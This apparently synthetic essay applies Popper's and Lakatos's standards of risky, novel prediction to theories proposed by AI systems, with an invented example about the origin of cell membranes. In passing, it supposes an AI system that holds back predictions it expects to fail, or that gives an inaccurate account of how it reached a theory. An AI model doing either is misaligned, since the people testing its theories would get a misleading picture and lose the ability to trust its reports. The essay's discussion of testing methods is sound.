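# Requiring AI-proposed theories to make novel, risky predictions

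## Why ask an AI-proposed theory for risky predictions

A theory is a set of general claims that explains known findings and implies others. Scientists judge a new theory partly by how well it explains existing results and partly by whether it leads them to unexpected ones. The unexpected results usually count for more, because a false theory seldom leads to them. In the twentieth century, the philosophers Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos turned this practice into explicit standards, with human theorists in mind. Those standards matter again now that an AI system can read thousands of papers and propose a theory of its own.

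Somebody has to decide whether an AI-proposed theory deserves any trust. That tester, whether a person, an institution or a second AI, may be unable to judge the theory well by reading it. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, describe how Krenn and two colleagues used AI algorithms to design gravitational wave detectors, which register faint ripples in space from distant cosmic collisions. The algorithms produced more than a dozen new designs that should, on paper, be more sensitive than the human ones. The physicists studied these designs for half a year and still could not work out the idea behind them. They could, however, calculate how well each design would perform, either by hand or with software independent of the algorithm that found it.

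Many theories allow no such calculation. An invented example concerns the origin of the complex cells that make up animals, plants and fungi, which contain elaborate internal membranes. Biologists widely accept that an ancestor of these cells took in a bacterium that became the mitochondrion, the part of the cell that supplies most of its energy. In the example, an AI system that has read all the literature on the subject claims that a second bacterial partner, since vanished, gave the ancestor the genes for one of its membrane systems. The theory accounts for every published finding. But the transfer would have happened some two billion years ago, and nobody can observe or repeat it.

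The system's account of all this would probably read very well. When a human author writes a careful, well-referenced argument, readers have some reason to infer competence, since writing it took years of study. A language model can defend a false claim in equally good prose, so the quality of its writing is much weaker evidence. Lakatos (1973) argued in a radio talk, *Science and Pseudoscience*, that a statement can be pseudoscientific even if it is highly plausible and everybody believes it, and that a theory can have supreme scientific value even if nobody understands it. So the tester should not credit the membrane theory for its fluency or mark down the detector designs because they baffle physicists. On Lakatos's view, only factual support counts, and the difficulty is to say which facts support a theory.

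### Why fit with known findings is weak evidence

The thousands of published findings that an AI-proposed theory explains support it much less than their number suggests. Suppose there are twenty findings on some question, and each was equally likely to come out either way. A theorist who knew nothing and wrote down all twenty answers in advance would get them all right about once in a million attempts. If the theorist instead read the answers first and wrote a theory to match, the theory would fit all twenty every time. A false theory written this way would fit as well as a true one, so the fit can't help anyone tell which it is.

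A system that has read the literature is in the position of the second theorist. It could also propose other explanations of the same membranes, such as that the genes came from the ancestor of the mitochondrion, from viruses, or a few at a time from many unrelated bacteria over a long period, and it could trim each account until it agreed with the published findings. If it can produce fifty mutually exclusive accounts that fit equally well, at most one is true, so without other evidence their average probability is at most two per cent. A tester who sees only one account may not realise that the system could have offered forty-nine others.

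Human theorists also read the literature and adjust their theories to fit it, but this takes them far more time and effort than it takes an AI system. A biologist might develop two or three serious theories in a career, and would discard the clumsy ones along the way, while an AI system can produce dozens in an afternoon.

Fit with known results is still useful, because it weeds out theories that contradict well-established findings. Sometimes a long-known result even counts heavily in a theory's favour. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, and Einstein's theory of gravitation gave the right figure. Physicists were impressed even though the anomaly was old, because the theory contained nothing that Einstein could have adjusted to produce the number. An AI-proposed theory would deserve the same credit if a tester could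 show that nothing in it could have been adjusted to fit the known result. That is hard to show when the system has absorbed nearly everything on the subject and nobody followed how it reached the theory. Testing the theory against a result that the system could not have read about avoids this difficulty.

### Popper's standard

Popper came to his standard through a contrast he noticed as a young man in Vienna. In *Science*, the opening chapter of *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) recalled working in 1919 with the psychologist Alfred Adler, who attributed much of human behaviour to feelings of inferiority. Popper told Adler about a child who did not seem to fit this theory. Adler immediately explained the case as a result of inferiority feelings, although he had never seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience", and Popper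 replied that with this new case it had presumably become thousand-and-one-fold.

Popper objected that Adler could have counted any case at all as a further confirmation of his theory. He imagined a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who gives his life trying to save the child. Adler's theory explains both men's actions by feelings of inferiority. The murderer needs to prove to himself that he dares to commit a crime, and the rescuer that he dares to attempt the rescue. Freud's psychoanalysis explains them just as easily, by attributing repression to the first man and sublimation to the second. Popper concluded that the endless stream of confirmations, which admirers saw as the great strength of these theories, was their weakness. If opposite kinds of behaviour both confirm a theory, observing either of them does not test it.

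Einstein's theory implied that the sun attracts light, so a star whose light passes close to the sun should appear shifted slightly away from it. The sun's glare normally hides such stars, but during an eclipse astronomers can photograph them and compare the picture with another of the same stars, taken at night. Arthur Eddington's expedition made the comparison in 1919 and found the shift. The prediction impressed Popper because it was risky. If the shift had been definitely absent, the theory would have been refuted, and everybody before Einstein would have expected no shift.

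Popper qualified that last remark in a footnote, noting that about half of the effect follows from classical physics if one treats light as a stream of projectiles. Finding only that starlight bends near the sun would therefore not have favoured Einstein over a Newtonian who held that view of light. They disagreed about how much it bends, so much of the risk in Einstein's prediction came from specifying the amount.

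Popper drew several conclusions from such cases, and a tester needs three of them. First, a good theory rules out certain events, and the more it rules out, the better. Second, confirmations are easy to find for nearly any theory, so they should count only when they come from predictions that could well have failed. Third, defenders can always rescue a theory from a failed prediction by adding an assumption or reinterpreting a term, but the rescue lowers the theory's scientific standing. Popper was especially scornful of vague predictions, which he called a soothsayer's trick, because they can hardly fail.

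The invented membrane theory can easily end up like Adler's. If a membrane protein in complex cells resembles a bacterial protein, the theory's defenders can attribute the resemblance to the vanished partner, and if it doesn't, they can say that two billion years of mutation have erased the resemblance. Defended this way, the theory rules out no finding about any protein.

The system could do better by using the theory to predict that the vanished partner's closest living relative, a bacterial lineage nobody has yet sequenced, carries four named genes in a stated order along its chromosome. This prediction is risky, meaning that it would probably fail if the theory were false. A biologist who had never heard of the vanished partner would have no reason to expect those four genes in that order, and most possible results of sequencing the chromosome would count against the theory.

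By contrast, the prediction that known membrane proteins in complex cells resemble bacterial ones is safe, because it would probably succeed whether or not the theory is true. The rival theories make it too, since complex cells could have inherited bacterial genes from the ancestor of the mitochondrion without any second partner. Even if a system made the same prediction about a hundred more proteins and was right every time, the tester would learn almost nothing about the vanished partner.

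Requiring risky predictions follows Popper's account of what makes a test worth running, but a tester who trusts a theory more because it passed goes further than Popper was willing to go. Popper wanted to separate science from pseudoscience, and he said plainly that he was not asking when a theory is true or acceptable. According to Lakatos, he also argued that every theory has a mathematical probability of zero whatever the evidence. Working scientists still routinely trust theories more after they pass tests, and Lakatos himself thought that Popper needed "a whiff of 'inductivism'", some principle that connects past success in tests with being closer to the truth.

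### Lakatos's version: core and protective belt

Scientists often keep a theory after a prediction fails, and they are sometimes right to, which is a problem for Popper's account. Lakatos revised the standard to allow for this in *The methodology of scientific research programmes* (1978), which reprints his 1970 essay. He distinguished a theory's hard core, the central claims its defenders keep when results go against it, from a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions. These are further claims, about instruments, conditions or side effects, that are needed to derive observable predictions from the core.

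In Newton's physics, the core is the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. Lakatos explained that if a planet strays from its calculated path, a Newtonian keeps the law of gravitation and checks his assumptions about how the atmosphere bends light. If those hold up, he may suppose that an unknown planet is pulling on the known one and calculate where it must be. Logic permits this. If the core C and the auxiliary assumptions A₁, …, Aₙ together imply a prediction P, and P turns out false, then at least one of C, A₁, …, Aₙ is false, but not necessarily C.

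In the membrane example, the core is the claim that a vanished partner supplied the genes. To predict the order of the four genes, the system must also assume that it has correctly identified the partner's living relative, that the gene order survived for two billion years in this lineage, and that the sequencing machine and its software can recover that order. If the observed order differs from the prediction, a defender can blame any of these assumptions and keep the claim about the partner. Nobody can test the core directly in the cases of interest here, so a defender can always respond this way.

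Lakatos allowed scientists to save a theory from a failed prediction by changing its auxiliary assumptions, but he required the change to predict something new. He considered a series of theories T₁, T₂, T₃, ..., in which each version changes the auxiliary assumptions of the one before to deal with an anomaly, while keeping its successes. The series makes theoretical progress if each new version predicts a novel fact that the previous version gave no reason to expect. It makes empirical progress if tests confirm some of these predictions. A series that does not make both kinds of progress is degenerating. A change that saves a theory from a failed prediction without yielding any new testable consequence is ad hoc.

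Suppose researchers sequence the lineage and find the four genes in the wrong order. A defender of the theory who replies only that the genes must have been shuffled at some point has made an ad hoc change. Another defender might propose that a particular mobile piece of DNA caused the shuffling. Its remains should then lie at the breaks between the genes, and a sister lineage that never acquired it should still have the original order. The second defender has made theoretical progress by adding two new predictions, either of which could fail, and will make empirical progress if a laboratory finds what the revised theory predicts.

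The distinction between the two sorts of progress matters more for an AI system than it did for Newton. Lakatos observed that analysis alone can show immediately whether a theory has additional testable content, but finding out whether any of it is correct may take an indefinite time. Only confirmed predictions are a reason to trust the theory. An AI system can easily keep adding new consequences to a theory, so a tester who rewarded it for doing so would mostly be measuring its productivity.

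Even confirmed predictions need care, because of what Lakatos called the tacking paradox. By his definitions, anyone can make a theory progressive by adding an unrelated claim that happens to be new and correct. For example, the system might add a good guess about some enzyme in the same unsequenced lineage to the membrane theory. The guess could be novel, risky and right, and still have no bearing on the vanished partner. Lakatos answered that an addition must be connected to the original theory more closely than by mere conjunction. He admitted that this amounts to a sort of simplicity requirement, which is less exact than the rest of his account. A tester therefore needs to ask how the prediction follows from the theory's core, as well as whether it comes true.

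### Where Lakatos departs from Popper

Popper treated refutation as the decisive event. Lakatos thought refutations were too common to decide anything, since every theory faces results it cannot explain. When Newton published his theory, it was common knowledge that it could not properly account for the moon's motion. Astronomers accepted Mercury's orbit as an anomaly 85 years before they accepted it as a refutation of Newton. If scientists had to drop a theory at its first clear failure, nearly all of them would have been irrational. Lakatos therefore held that the history of science in a sense falsifies the naive versions of Popper's doctrine, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains. He also credited Popper with a more sophisticated version and presented his own work as an extension of it.

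Lakatos thought that striking predictions that come true are what count, and wrote that a few are enough to tilt the balance in a theory's favour. His favourite example was Halley's comet. In Newton's time most people took comets for divine warnings, and in a little-known theory of Kepler's, they moved in straight lines. Neither view gave any reason to expect a comet to return. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to calculate that one would return after more than seventy years, and it did, after he and Newton had died.

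Popper usually described a test as a contest between one theory and the facts. Lakatos argued that a test always involves a rival theory too, and that a theory is falsified only when a better one exists. The better theory must explain everything the old one got right and predict novel facts, some of which have been confirmed. The membrane theory therefore competes with the accounts that trace the genes to the mitochondrion's ancestor, to viruses or to many separate bacteria. If one of these accounts also implied the four genes in that order, finding them would not favour the vanished partner.

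Lakatos allowed that a young research programme may need decades before its predictions start to come true, and he thought it was not dishonest to stay with a degenerating one in the hope of reviving it. That leniency suited physicists, who had whole careers to work on a programme and had to think up each new auxiliary assumption themselves. But an AI system never runs short of auxiliary assumptions, and if the tester gives it unlimited time, it can protect the core of its theory forever. Popper was stricter, and demanded that scientists agree in advance which observations would refute the theory. Lakatos made a similar demand when he wrote that honesty requires keeping the record public. A sensible tester would probably follow Popper in agreeing beforehand what would count as failure, and follow Lakatos in not treating a single failure as fatal and in counting every repair that predicts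 nothing new against the theory.

Both standards also depend on the word "novel", which philosophers use in more than one sense. A novel prediction may concern a result the theorist did not know, or only one the theorist did not use in building the theory. A prediction can also be novel without being risky. For example, it is safe to predict that the next membrane protein anyone sequences will resemble some bacterial protein, even though the result is unknown.

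A tester who wants to hold an AI-proposed theory to these standards has to take the following steps:

1. Derive predictions from the core and fix them in writing, along with the results that would count as failure.
2. Check that each prediction is novel.
3. Estimate how likely each would be to succeed if the theory were false.
4. Settle who chooses which predictions to expose, that is, to submit for test, since a system that chooses for itself could hold back the ones it expects to fail.
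5. Work out how often a system with no insight at all would pass.
6. Run the tests and publish every result.
7. Decide how far the results bear on the core, and what to do about a theory that nobody can test in time.

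## Deriving the predictions and fixing them in writing

Before anyone collects data, the tester needs a document from which a stranger could work out what the theory predicts and which results would count against it. An AI system can write such a document in minutes, so the tester can be demanding about what goes into it.

### What a submission contains

The submission starts with the theory's claims and the range of cases they cover. In the membrane example, the AI system has to specify which membrane system the vanished partner's genes built and list any groups of organisms to which the claim does not apply. If it lists the exceptions only after the results are in, it can count every failed prediction as an exception.

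The next step is to fix the auxiliary assumptions. A recent dispute in psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language, shows what happens when researchers leave one open. Surprisal theory holds that the less predictable a word is, the longer people take to read it. It measures unpredictability as −log p(word | preceding words), and the probability p has to come from some language model. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) proves that, for any pattern of reading difficulty, one can construct a language model that reproduces it. Unless researchers specify the language model, the theory therefore rules out no pattern of reading difficulty.

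Researchers had tacitly assumed that language models that fit their training text better would also predict reading times better. That assumption made it possible for the theory to fail, and it did, because larger models predict reading times better only up to a point and then get worse. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) asks researchers to commit explicitly to the models they consider plausible, and warns against picking the best predictor from dozens or hundreds of models. A tester should ask an AI system for the same kind of commitment.

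The submission then needs each prediction, with the steps that lead to it. Suppose that one group of amoebae still carries the four membrane genes side by side, in the order g₁, g₂, g₃, g₄. The system might reason as follows:

1. The partner passed the four genes to the ancestor in a single stretch of DNA.
2. The amoebae have kept that stretch in its original order.
3. The partner therefore had the genes in the order g₁, g₂, g₃, g₄.
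4. Lineage L, which nobody has yet sequenced, is the partner's closest living relative and has kept the same order.
5. Sequencing will therefore show g₁, g₂, g₃, g₄ on L's chromosome.

Besides the familiar assumptions about L and the sequencing machine, writing out the steps exposes the assumptions that the genes travelled together and that the amoebae never shuffled them. If the prediction fails, the tester has a list of the claims that could be at fault. A defender who wants to blame something else has to present that openly as a change to the theory.

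Some theories can be written as computer programs, and anyone can then derive their predictions by running them. Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, describe AutoCog, a system that does this for theories of how people choose between products rated by several experts. According to one of its theories, a given advantage matters less when the ratings are high, so a step from 0 to 1 matters more than a step from 4 to 5. The researchers ran this program and its rivals on the same ratings and built trials on which their predictions differed. They registered three hypotheses, each with its statistical test, before testing them on new participants.

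One of these hypotheses was that a difference in ratings would have less influence if all the ratings were higher. Participants chose the target option 77.4 per cent of the time when the ratings were low and 74.5 per cent when they were high. This difference passed the registered test, which looked only for a difference in the predicted direction (p = 0.036), although its 95 per cent confidence interval just included zero. The evidence is weak, but readers can take the p-value at face value because the researchers chose the test before seeing the data. If they had chosen it afterwards, the result would have been hard to take seriously.

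Writing a theory as a program does not guarantee that the program's predictions follow from the theory. Jagadish and colleagues acknowledge that AutoCog checks whether each program runs and fits the data, but not whether the code matches the theory stated in words. A successful prediction therefore supports the program, but it supports the verbal theory only if the two match.

Finally, the submission must state what rival theories predict about the same observation. If the membrane genes came from the ancestor of the mitochondrion, their order should appear in that ancestor's relatives, and there is no reason to expect it in L. If they came a few at a time from many unrelated bacteria, no single lineage should have all four in order. A system could make its own prediction look distinctive by describing the rivals badly, so it would be better for the tester to have a supporter of each rival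 write its entry.

### A record for each prediction

In *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale*, Jansen, Clark and colleagues (2026) developed a compact format for individual predictions. They needed it to compare later research with thousands of predictions from Theorizer, their system for writing theories from published papers. Each record has four parts: the prediction itself, the signals that researchers would use to measure it, the comparison that a study must report to count as a test, and the criteria for support and contradiction. They included the third part to stop loosely related results from being counted as evidence.

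The record for the membrane theory might look like this, with numerical limits invented for illustration:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Prediction | L's chromosome carries g₁, g₂, g₃ and g₄ in that order, with at most two other genes between neighbours. The reverse order counts as the same, since it depends only on the direction of reading. |
| Signals | The position of each gene on the chromosome. A stretch of DNA counts as one of the four genes if its protein matches the amoeba version at 35 per cent or more of its positions. |
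| Required comparison | A laboratory sequences the complete chromosome from two separately collected samples of L, and runs the same search on twenty bacterial lineages that the theory does not link to the partner. |
| Criteria | *Support:* both samples have the four genes as predicted, and at most one of the twenty other lineages does. *Contradiction:* both chromosomes are complete, and in both a gene is missing, out of order or too far from its neighbour. *No evidence:* anything else. |

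The test includes the twenty other lineages because an order that is common among bacteria would not be evidence of the partner. The "no evidence" category is necessary because a laboratory may fail to get a complete chromosome. But a defender of the theory could misuse this category by calling a chromosome that counts against the theory incomplete, so the tester should decide in advance how complete a chromosome has to be.

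Jansen and colleagues' format has no place for the derivation, the auxiliary assumptions or the predictions of rival theories, so it can only be part of a submission.

### Records that can hardly fail

One could easily write a worse record for the same theory. "L will show genomic affinities with complex cells" is too vague to fail, because any two genomes have something in common. "L will share more membrane genes with complex cells than other bacteria do" gives a direction but no threshold, so a surplus of one gene might be enough, and the defender can choose which other bacteria to compare. "Some relative of the partner carries the four genes in order" specifies the genes but doesn't limit which relatives count. If L lacks the genes, the defender can always propose another lineage that nobody has sequenced.

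A record can have these faults even when every part is filled in. One of Theorizer's theories concerns tutoring software in which a language model plays several characters, such as a teacher and classmates. The theory implies that adding more kinds of characters makes students more engaged or gives them a stronger sense of company. It also implies that "excessive agent complexity" makes learning less efficient, but the record contains no figure for how much is excessive.

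A language model then looked for evidence in 14 recent papers and counted the same paper as support for both predictions. In that paper, students' cognitive levels rose as the number of characters increased towards four, then levelled off, and fell once there were more than six. The first record required a measure of engagement or a sense of company, but the result concerned neither. The second specified a measure of efficiency "or related outcomes", which could include nearly anything. The theory received a perfect score for precision, although nobody had defined how many characters were too many. A defender could therefore also have explained a steady rise by saying that the software never had too many characters, or a steady fall by saying that it had too many from the start.

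A tester could try to catch such faults by having a judge rate each submission. *NOVA-Test* (2026) does something similar with research hypotheses written by language models. It examines the analogy behind each hypothesis, compares the hypothesis with the closest earlier work and requires a plan for showing it to be false. On 12 problems in machine learning and computer science, the resulting hypotheses had an average falsifiability score of 4.79, compared with 4.46 for hypotheses from a single prompt and 4.21 for those written after a literature search. The differences were statistically significant, but 12 problems is a small sample. The procedure also makes the model write a plan for falsification, so it is unsurprising that its hypotheses look more falsifiable.

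A falsifiability score is an opinion about whether somebody could test the hypothesis. The judge doesn't run the test, so a false hypothesis can score highly. A safe hypothesis can also score highly, because a clear description of the falsifying result doesn't make that result likely. Language models may also be poor judges. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) asked six recent models to rate the novelty of research ideas and found that they strongly favoured the middle of the scale. Ratings may be good enough for sending back vague records, but they give the tester no reason to trust a theory.

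### Whether the prediction comes from the theory

As the tacking paradox showed, a correct prediction may have nothing to do with the theory it is attached to. This is a particular risk with language models, which are trained on so much published science that they can often guess a study's result without using any theory. When Jansen and colleagues had a model write theories from memory, aiming for accuracy, later papers supported its predictions 88 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for theories built from the literature.

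Suppose most bacteria related to L have the four genes in the order g₁, g₂, g₃, g₄. A system with this information would predict the same order in L even if it had never considered a vanished partner. It could still give a convincing derivation of the prediction from the membrane theory. If a laboratory then sequenced L and found this order, the theory would get undeserved credit. This can happen without dishonesty, because a language model asked what a theory predicts may draw on everything it has learned and may be unable to identify which part of its answer came from the theory.

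The tester can check this by giving the written theory, without its predictions, to a reader who has not seen them and asking what it implies about the genes in L. The tester then deletes the core from the text and asks a second reader the same question. If only the first reader arrives at the predicted order, the prediction probably depends on the core. If both do, the prediction comes from the auxiliary assumptions or from general knowledge, and its success would provide no evidence about the partner. If neither does, the derivation relies on something the system hasn't written down, and the submission needs more work.

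Deleting the core takes some care because the assumption that L is the partner's closest living relative also reveals the core, so the tester has to reword it. The text also mentions the order of the genes in amoebae, and a reader who sees only one order may guess without any reason that L has the same one. It might be better to replace the core with a rival claim, such as that the genes came from the mitochondrion's ancestor. If the prediction depends on the core, the reader should then expect the genes in a different lineage.

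Nobody seems to have published a trial of this check on AI-proposed theories, so the case for it rests mainly on reasoning. The nearest experiments test whether an explanation of an AI model's behaviour helps a reader predict what the model will do. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the reader predicts a model's answer to a new question, first without an explanation of its earlier answer and then with one. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses the same two phases with human and language-model readers. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) offers a precedent for deletion. It takes models that predict people's choices in psychology experiments and removes first the instructions and then the content of the task from their input. In 18 of 27 experiments, the predictions got worse with each removal.

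A language model would be the cheapest reader, but it has the same kind of general knowledge as the system that wrote the theory. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that predicts a person's profession from a short biography. Half of the classifier outputs in the test were correct, so a model that always gave the right profession would score 0.5. The models scored above 0.7 on several datasets when told only the task and the possible answers, so they made many of the same mistakes as the classifiers. Explanations of how the classifiers worked improved the models' predictions only slightly.

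Poché and colleagues also replaced the names of the professions with labels such as "Class 1", to force readers to use the explanations. A dummy explanation that only revealed which profession each label stood for then did better than every real one. A written theory can leak the answer in the same way if the prediction is hidden in its claims or scope, because the reader would then repeat it without deriving anything.

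These readers were fairly small models that did no step-by-step reasoning, and stronger ones may make more use of the text. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested five readers, up to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, on models' explanations of their own behaviour. Explanations from models not trained to explain themselves didn't improve the readers' predictions. Explanations from trained models were more specific but often wrong, and they made the strong readers' predictions worse. The strong readers were evidently using the text, which is encouraging for the check, but a confident, invalid derivation could therefore mislead them.

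For now, the best reader is probably a human scientist from a neighbouring field, who can follow the derivation but is unlikely to know the answer already. If the tester uses a language model instead, the model should first answer the question without the theory, so that the tester can see how much it would have guessed anyway.

### What registration changes

Once the tester has accepted the submission, somebody has to store it where neither the system nor its operators can alter it. Human researchers have tried several versions of this. The strictest is the registered report, which the journal *Cortex* introduced in 2013 and which over 300 journals now offer, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*. Reviewers assess the hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before the researchers collect any data. If the journal accepts the plan, it commits to publishing the paper whatever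 the results, provided the researchers follow the plan. They can make only minor changes, with the editor's approval, but can add unplanned analyses afterwards.

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis tested in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers, but in only 44 per cent of the registered reports. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites this comparison and another in which 60 per cent of registered reports had null results, five times the rate in ordinary articles.

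Researchers choose which format to use, and they may choose registered reports for hypotheses they already doubt, so the comparison can't establish that about half of the successes in ordinary papers would disappear if researchers had to commit themselves in advance. They don't seem to choose registered reports for dull hypotheses, however. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers and rated the registered reports as much more rigorous and no less novel or creative.

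The format prevents researchers from adjusting their hypotheses to the data and journals from rejecting disappointing results. Ordinary preregistration, in which researchers post a plan but journals still decide after seeing the results, prevents only the first, and studies disagree about whether it lowers the share of positive results. Much of the difference that Scheel and her colleagues found may therefore come from the journals' promise to publish.

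A tester of AI-proposed theories should fix the submission in advance and commit to publishing the outcome of every test in it. The stored copy should include the date and the exact version of the AI system, because a later version may have been trained on the results. If the system derives further predictions after results start to arrive, the tester should treat them as a new submission with its own records and derivations.

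## Checking that a prediction is novel

A dated submission shows that the system made its predictions before the tester ran the tests, but somebody may have reported the same measurement years ago in an appendix that the system has read and the tester hasn't. So before paying a laboratory, the tester has to decide which sense of "novel" to use and check each prediction against it.

### Unknown results and unused results

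In 1970 Lakatos defined a result as novel for a theory if nobody knew it when the theorist built the theory. Philosophers call this temporal novelty. Critics objected that the date of a discovery seems to have no bearing on how well it supports a theory, as Pizzochero and Ratti recount in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* (2026). In 1973 the philosopher Elie Zahar proposed that a result is novel if the theorist did not use it to build the theory, even if it was already known. John Worrall developed this idea, now called use-novelty.

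The anomaly in Mercury's orbit shows how the two can come apart. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported it in 1859, and later measurements put it at about 43 arcseconds per century, an arcsecond being 1/3600 of a degree. In 1915 Einstein derived the extra turn per orbit as

Δφ = 6πGM / c²a(1 − e²)

where G is the gravitational constant, M the sun's mass, c the speed of light, and a and e the size and elongation of the orbit. Astronomers and physicists had already measured every quantity on the right. The formula gives 43 arcseconds per century with nothing left to adjust, so the result had use-novelty although it was more than fifty years old.

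In 1913 Einstein and his friend Michele Besso used an earlier version of general relativity to calculate the advance of Mercury's perihelion, and got only 18 arcseconds per century. Einstein kept that version for two more years, and later listed the wrong figure among his reasons for abandoning it. Mercury's orbit therefore played some part in his choice of theory, although he never adjusted the final theory to fit it. An AI system can use a known result in the same way on a much larger scale. If it drafts fifty theories and discards the forty-nine that don't match the result, the remaining theory's agreement with it is weak evidence, even though the system never adjusted that theory to fit.

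Worrall's version of use-novelty also allows a result used to build a theory to support choosing one version of that theory over another. Suppose the membrane theory leaves open when the vanished partner joined the ancestor, and the system sets the date at 1.8 billion years ago to agree with a fossil. Someone who already believes in the partner then has a reason to prefer that date to others. But the fossil doesn't support the partner's existence, because the system would have chosen another date if the fossil had been older.

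### Whether novelty matters in itself

Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether a predicted result supports a theory more than the same result would if the theorist had built the theory to fit it. They call the latter accommodation. William Whewell thought that prediction had a special force, while John Stuart Mill thought that it mainly impressed the uninformed. Mill's side has a simple argument. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a theory T given a result E is

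P(T | E) = P(E | T) × P(T) / P(E)

and nothing in the formula refers to the date of E or to what the theorist had in mind. If two people arrive at the same theory, one before the result and one after, it would be odd to believe the theory when the first presents it and doubt it when the second does.

In a 1989 article in *Science*, the historian Stephen Brush surveyed what physicists wrote about general relativity in the years after the 1919 eclipse. The eclipse made the theory famous, but he found little sign that physicists gave the bending of light extra weight because Einstein had predicted it. Some considered Mercury's orbit the stronger evidence. Brush thought they had a good reason, since other theorists had tried for decades to explain Mercury's orbit and failed, whereas nobody had yet had time to look for another explanation of the light bending.

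Defenders of prediction can accept the formula and reply that the tester still has to estimate P(T), the probability of the theory before the result, and that how the theorist found the theory is evidence about it. Roger White argued along these lines in *Mind* in 2003. If a theorist set out to fit a result, the fit needs no further explanation, since any competent theorist could have managed it. Agreement the theorist wasn't aiming for does need explaining, and a good explanation is that the theorist's way of choosing theories tends to lead to true ones. The prediction then supports the theory indirectly, by showing that its source is reliable.

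Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober gave a more specific reason in 2004. Measurements contain errors, and a theorist with enough freedom can fit the errors along with the truth, which statisticians call overfitting. If ten measurements lie roughly on a straight line, a curve with ten adjustable coefficients can pass exactly through all of them, but it will probably predict the eleventh badly. Hitchcock and Sober compared a theorist who fits all the data with one who fits some of the data and correctly predicts the rest. The second theorist's success is evidence that she has not overfitted. But they accepted that a tester who can see that both curves are suitably simple does not need that evidence, and may even prefer the curve that draws on more data.

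The argument about overfitting applies best to a system that can keep adjusting a theory until it fits every finding. Suppose the system has read a thousand findings about membranes, and fifty of them are wrong because of contaminated samples and similar errors. A true theory should conflict with at least some of those fifty. A theory that accounts for all thousand has been fitted to the errors too, so a perfect record ought to worry the tester. If the theory were a curve, the tester could count its coefficients to see how much freedom the theorist had to fit the data. A theory in words has no coefficients, and an AI system can qualify it in thousands of small ways without making it look contrived.

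White's argument also applies, but only to a point. A successful prediction suggests that the system has some skill, but that skill may be guessing experimental results from general knowledge, which language models can do without any theory. Mill's side is right when the tester fully understands the theory and knows its rivals. The tester here does neither, and so needs to know whether the system had seen the result.

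One partial substitute that requires no history is to take a known result that the theory explains, reverse it, and ask a second AI to adapt the theory to the reversed result. If a small change to an auxiliary assumption is enough, the theory's agreement with the original result was weak evidence for it. This test can only show how flexible the theory is, and if the second AI fails, it may not have searched hard enough.

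### Why a language model's novelty is hard to verify

Historians can often find out what a human theorist knew. Einstein and Besso's calculations survive, and so do the letters in which Einstein explained why he changed his mind. No comparable record shows which documents contributed to a language model's theory, because training adjusts billions of numbers a little in response to each batch of text. The model can write an account of how it reached the theory, but that account may not be accurate.

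In *The Refutability Gap* (2026), the mathematician Elchanan Mossel argued that claims that language models have produced new science fail Popper's standard of refutability. Companies assemble much of the training data privately, and the public has no tools for searching it. Even a search might miss the relevant passage, because a model can learn a finding in one language or notation and reproduce it in another. Companies also keep updating their models, so even the original team may be unable to repeat its experiment. And when researchers leave out their conversations with the model, readers can't tell how much of the discovery came from the prompts.

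Mossel wants four things made public before anyone accepts a discovery as an AI system's own: the training code, the full training data in searchable form, the model's architecture and weights, and the complete record of prompts and responses. He applied this standard to a project in which the mathematician Terence Tao and researchers at Google DeepMind used the AI system AlphaEvolve on 67 research problems. He praised the choice of problems and the limited time. But he objected that many of the problems had full or partial solutions in the literature, and that an insight from one participant's session might have leaked into another's.

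This criticism affects the two senses of novelty differently. One earlier paper would refute the claim that nobody had published a result, but only the company could refute the claim that its system did not use the result, and perhaps even the company could not. Mossel's examples also mix novelty with difficulty. He cites an analysis which found that ordinary search methods could produce some of the matrix-multiplication algorithms credited to AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system. This suggests those algorithms were easier to find than people had supposed, but they could still have been new.

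His full standard would exclude nearly every system a tester is likely to meet, because the companies with the strongest models keep their training data private. A more modest version would let an independent auditor search the data in confidence for the predicted result. The prediction would not count as novel if the auditor found it, but failing to find it would not establish novelty, since the data might contain a reworded version.

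### New inputs that resemble old ones

Even open training data would not always show whether a prediction is novel, because a system can have learned from very similar results. Pizzochero and Ratti centred their argument on this problem, starting by adapting White's definitions to machine-learning models. A model's correct output for an input is an accommodation if training selected the model to give that output for that input, and a prediction otherwise. They rejected a literal reading of these definitions, which would count every correct output for an unseen input as a prediction, arguing that training selects a model for the patterns it captures, not for its outputs on individual inputs.

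To illustrate the point, they trained a small neural network to detect breast cancer in images of lymph node tissue from one Dutch hospital. They measured how often it ranked a random cancerous image above a random healthy one. It did so 98 per cent of the time on unseen images from the same hospital, and 94 per cent on images from a second hospital, which stained its slides differently. They classed the successes at the first hospital as pure accommodations, since those images shared all their patterns with the training images. The successes at the second hospital were partly predictions, because the staining was new but the signs of cancer were the same.

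They then scored how far each input lies from the training data. The score is the average distance between the model's internal representation of the input and those of the k most similar training inputs, scaled so that 0 means a match and 1 means nothing in common. With k = 10, the median score at the second hospital was 0.11 for images the network classified correctly and 0.19 for those it got wrong. So the network tended to fail on the images least like its training data, where a correct classification would have been most like a real prediction.

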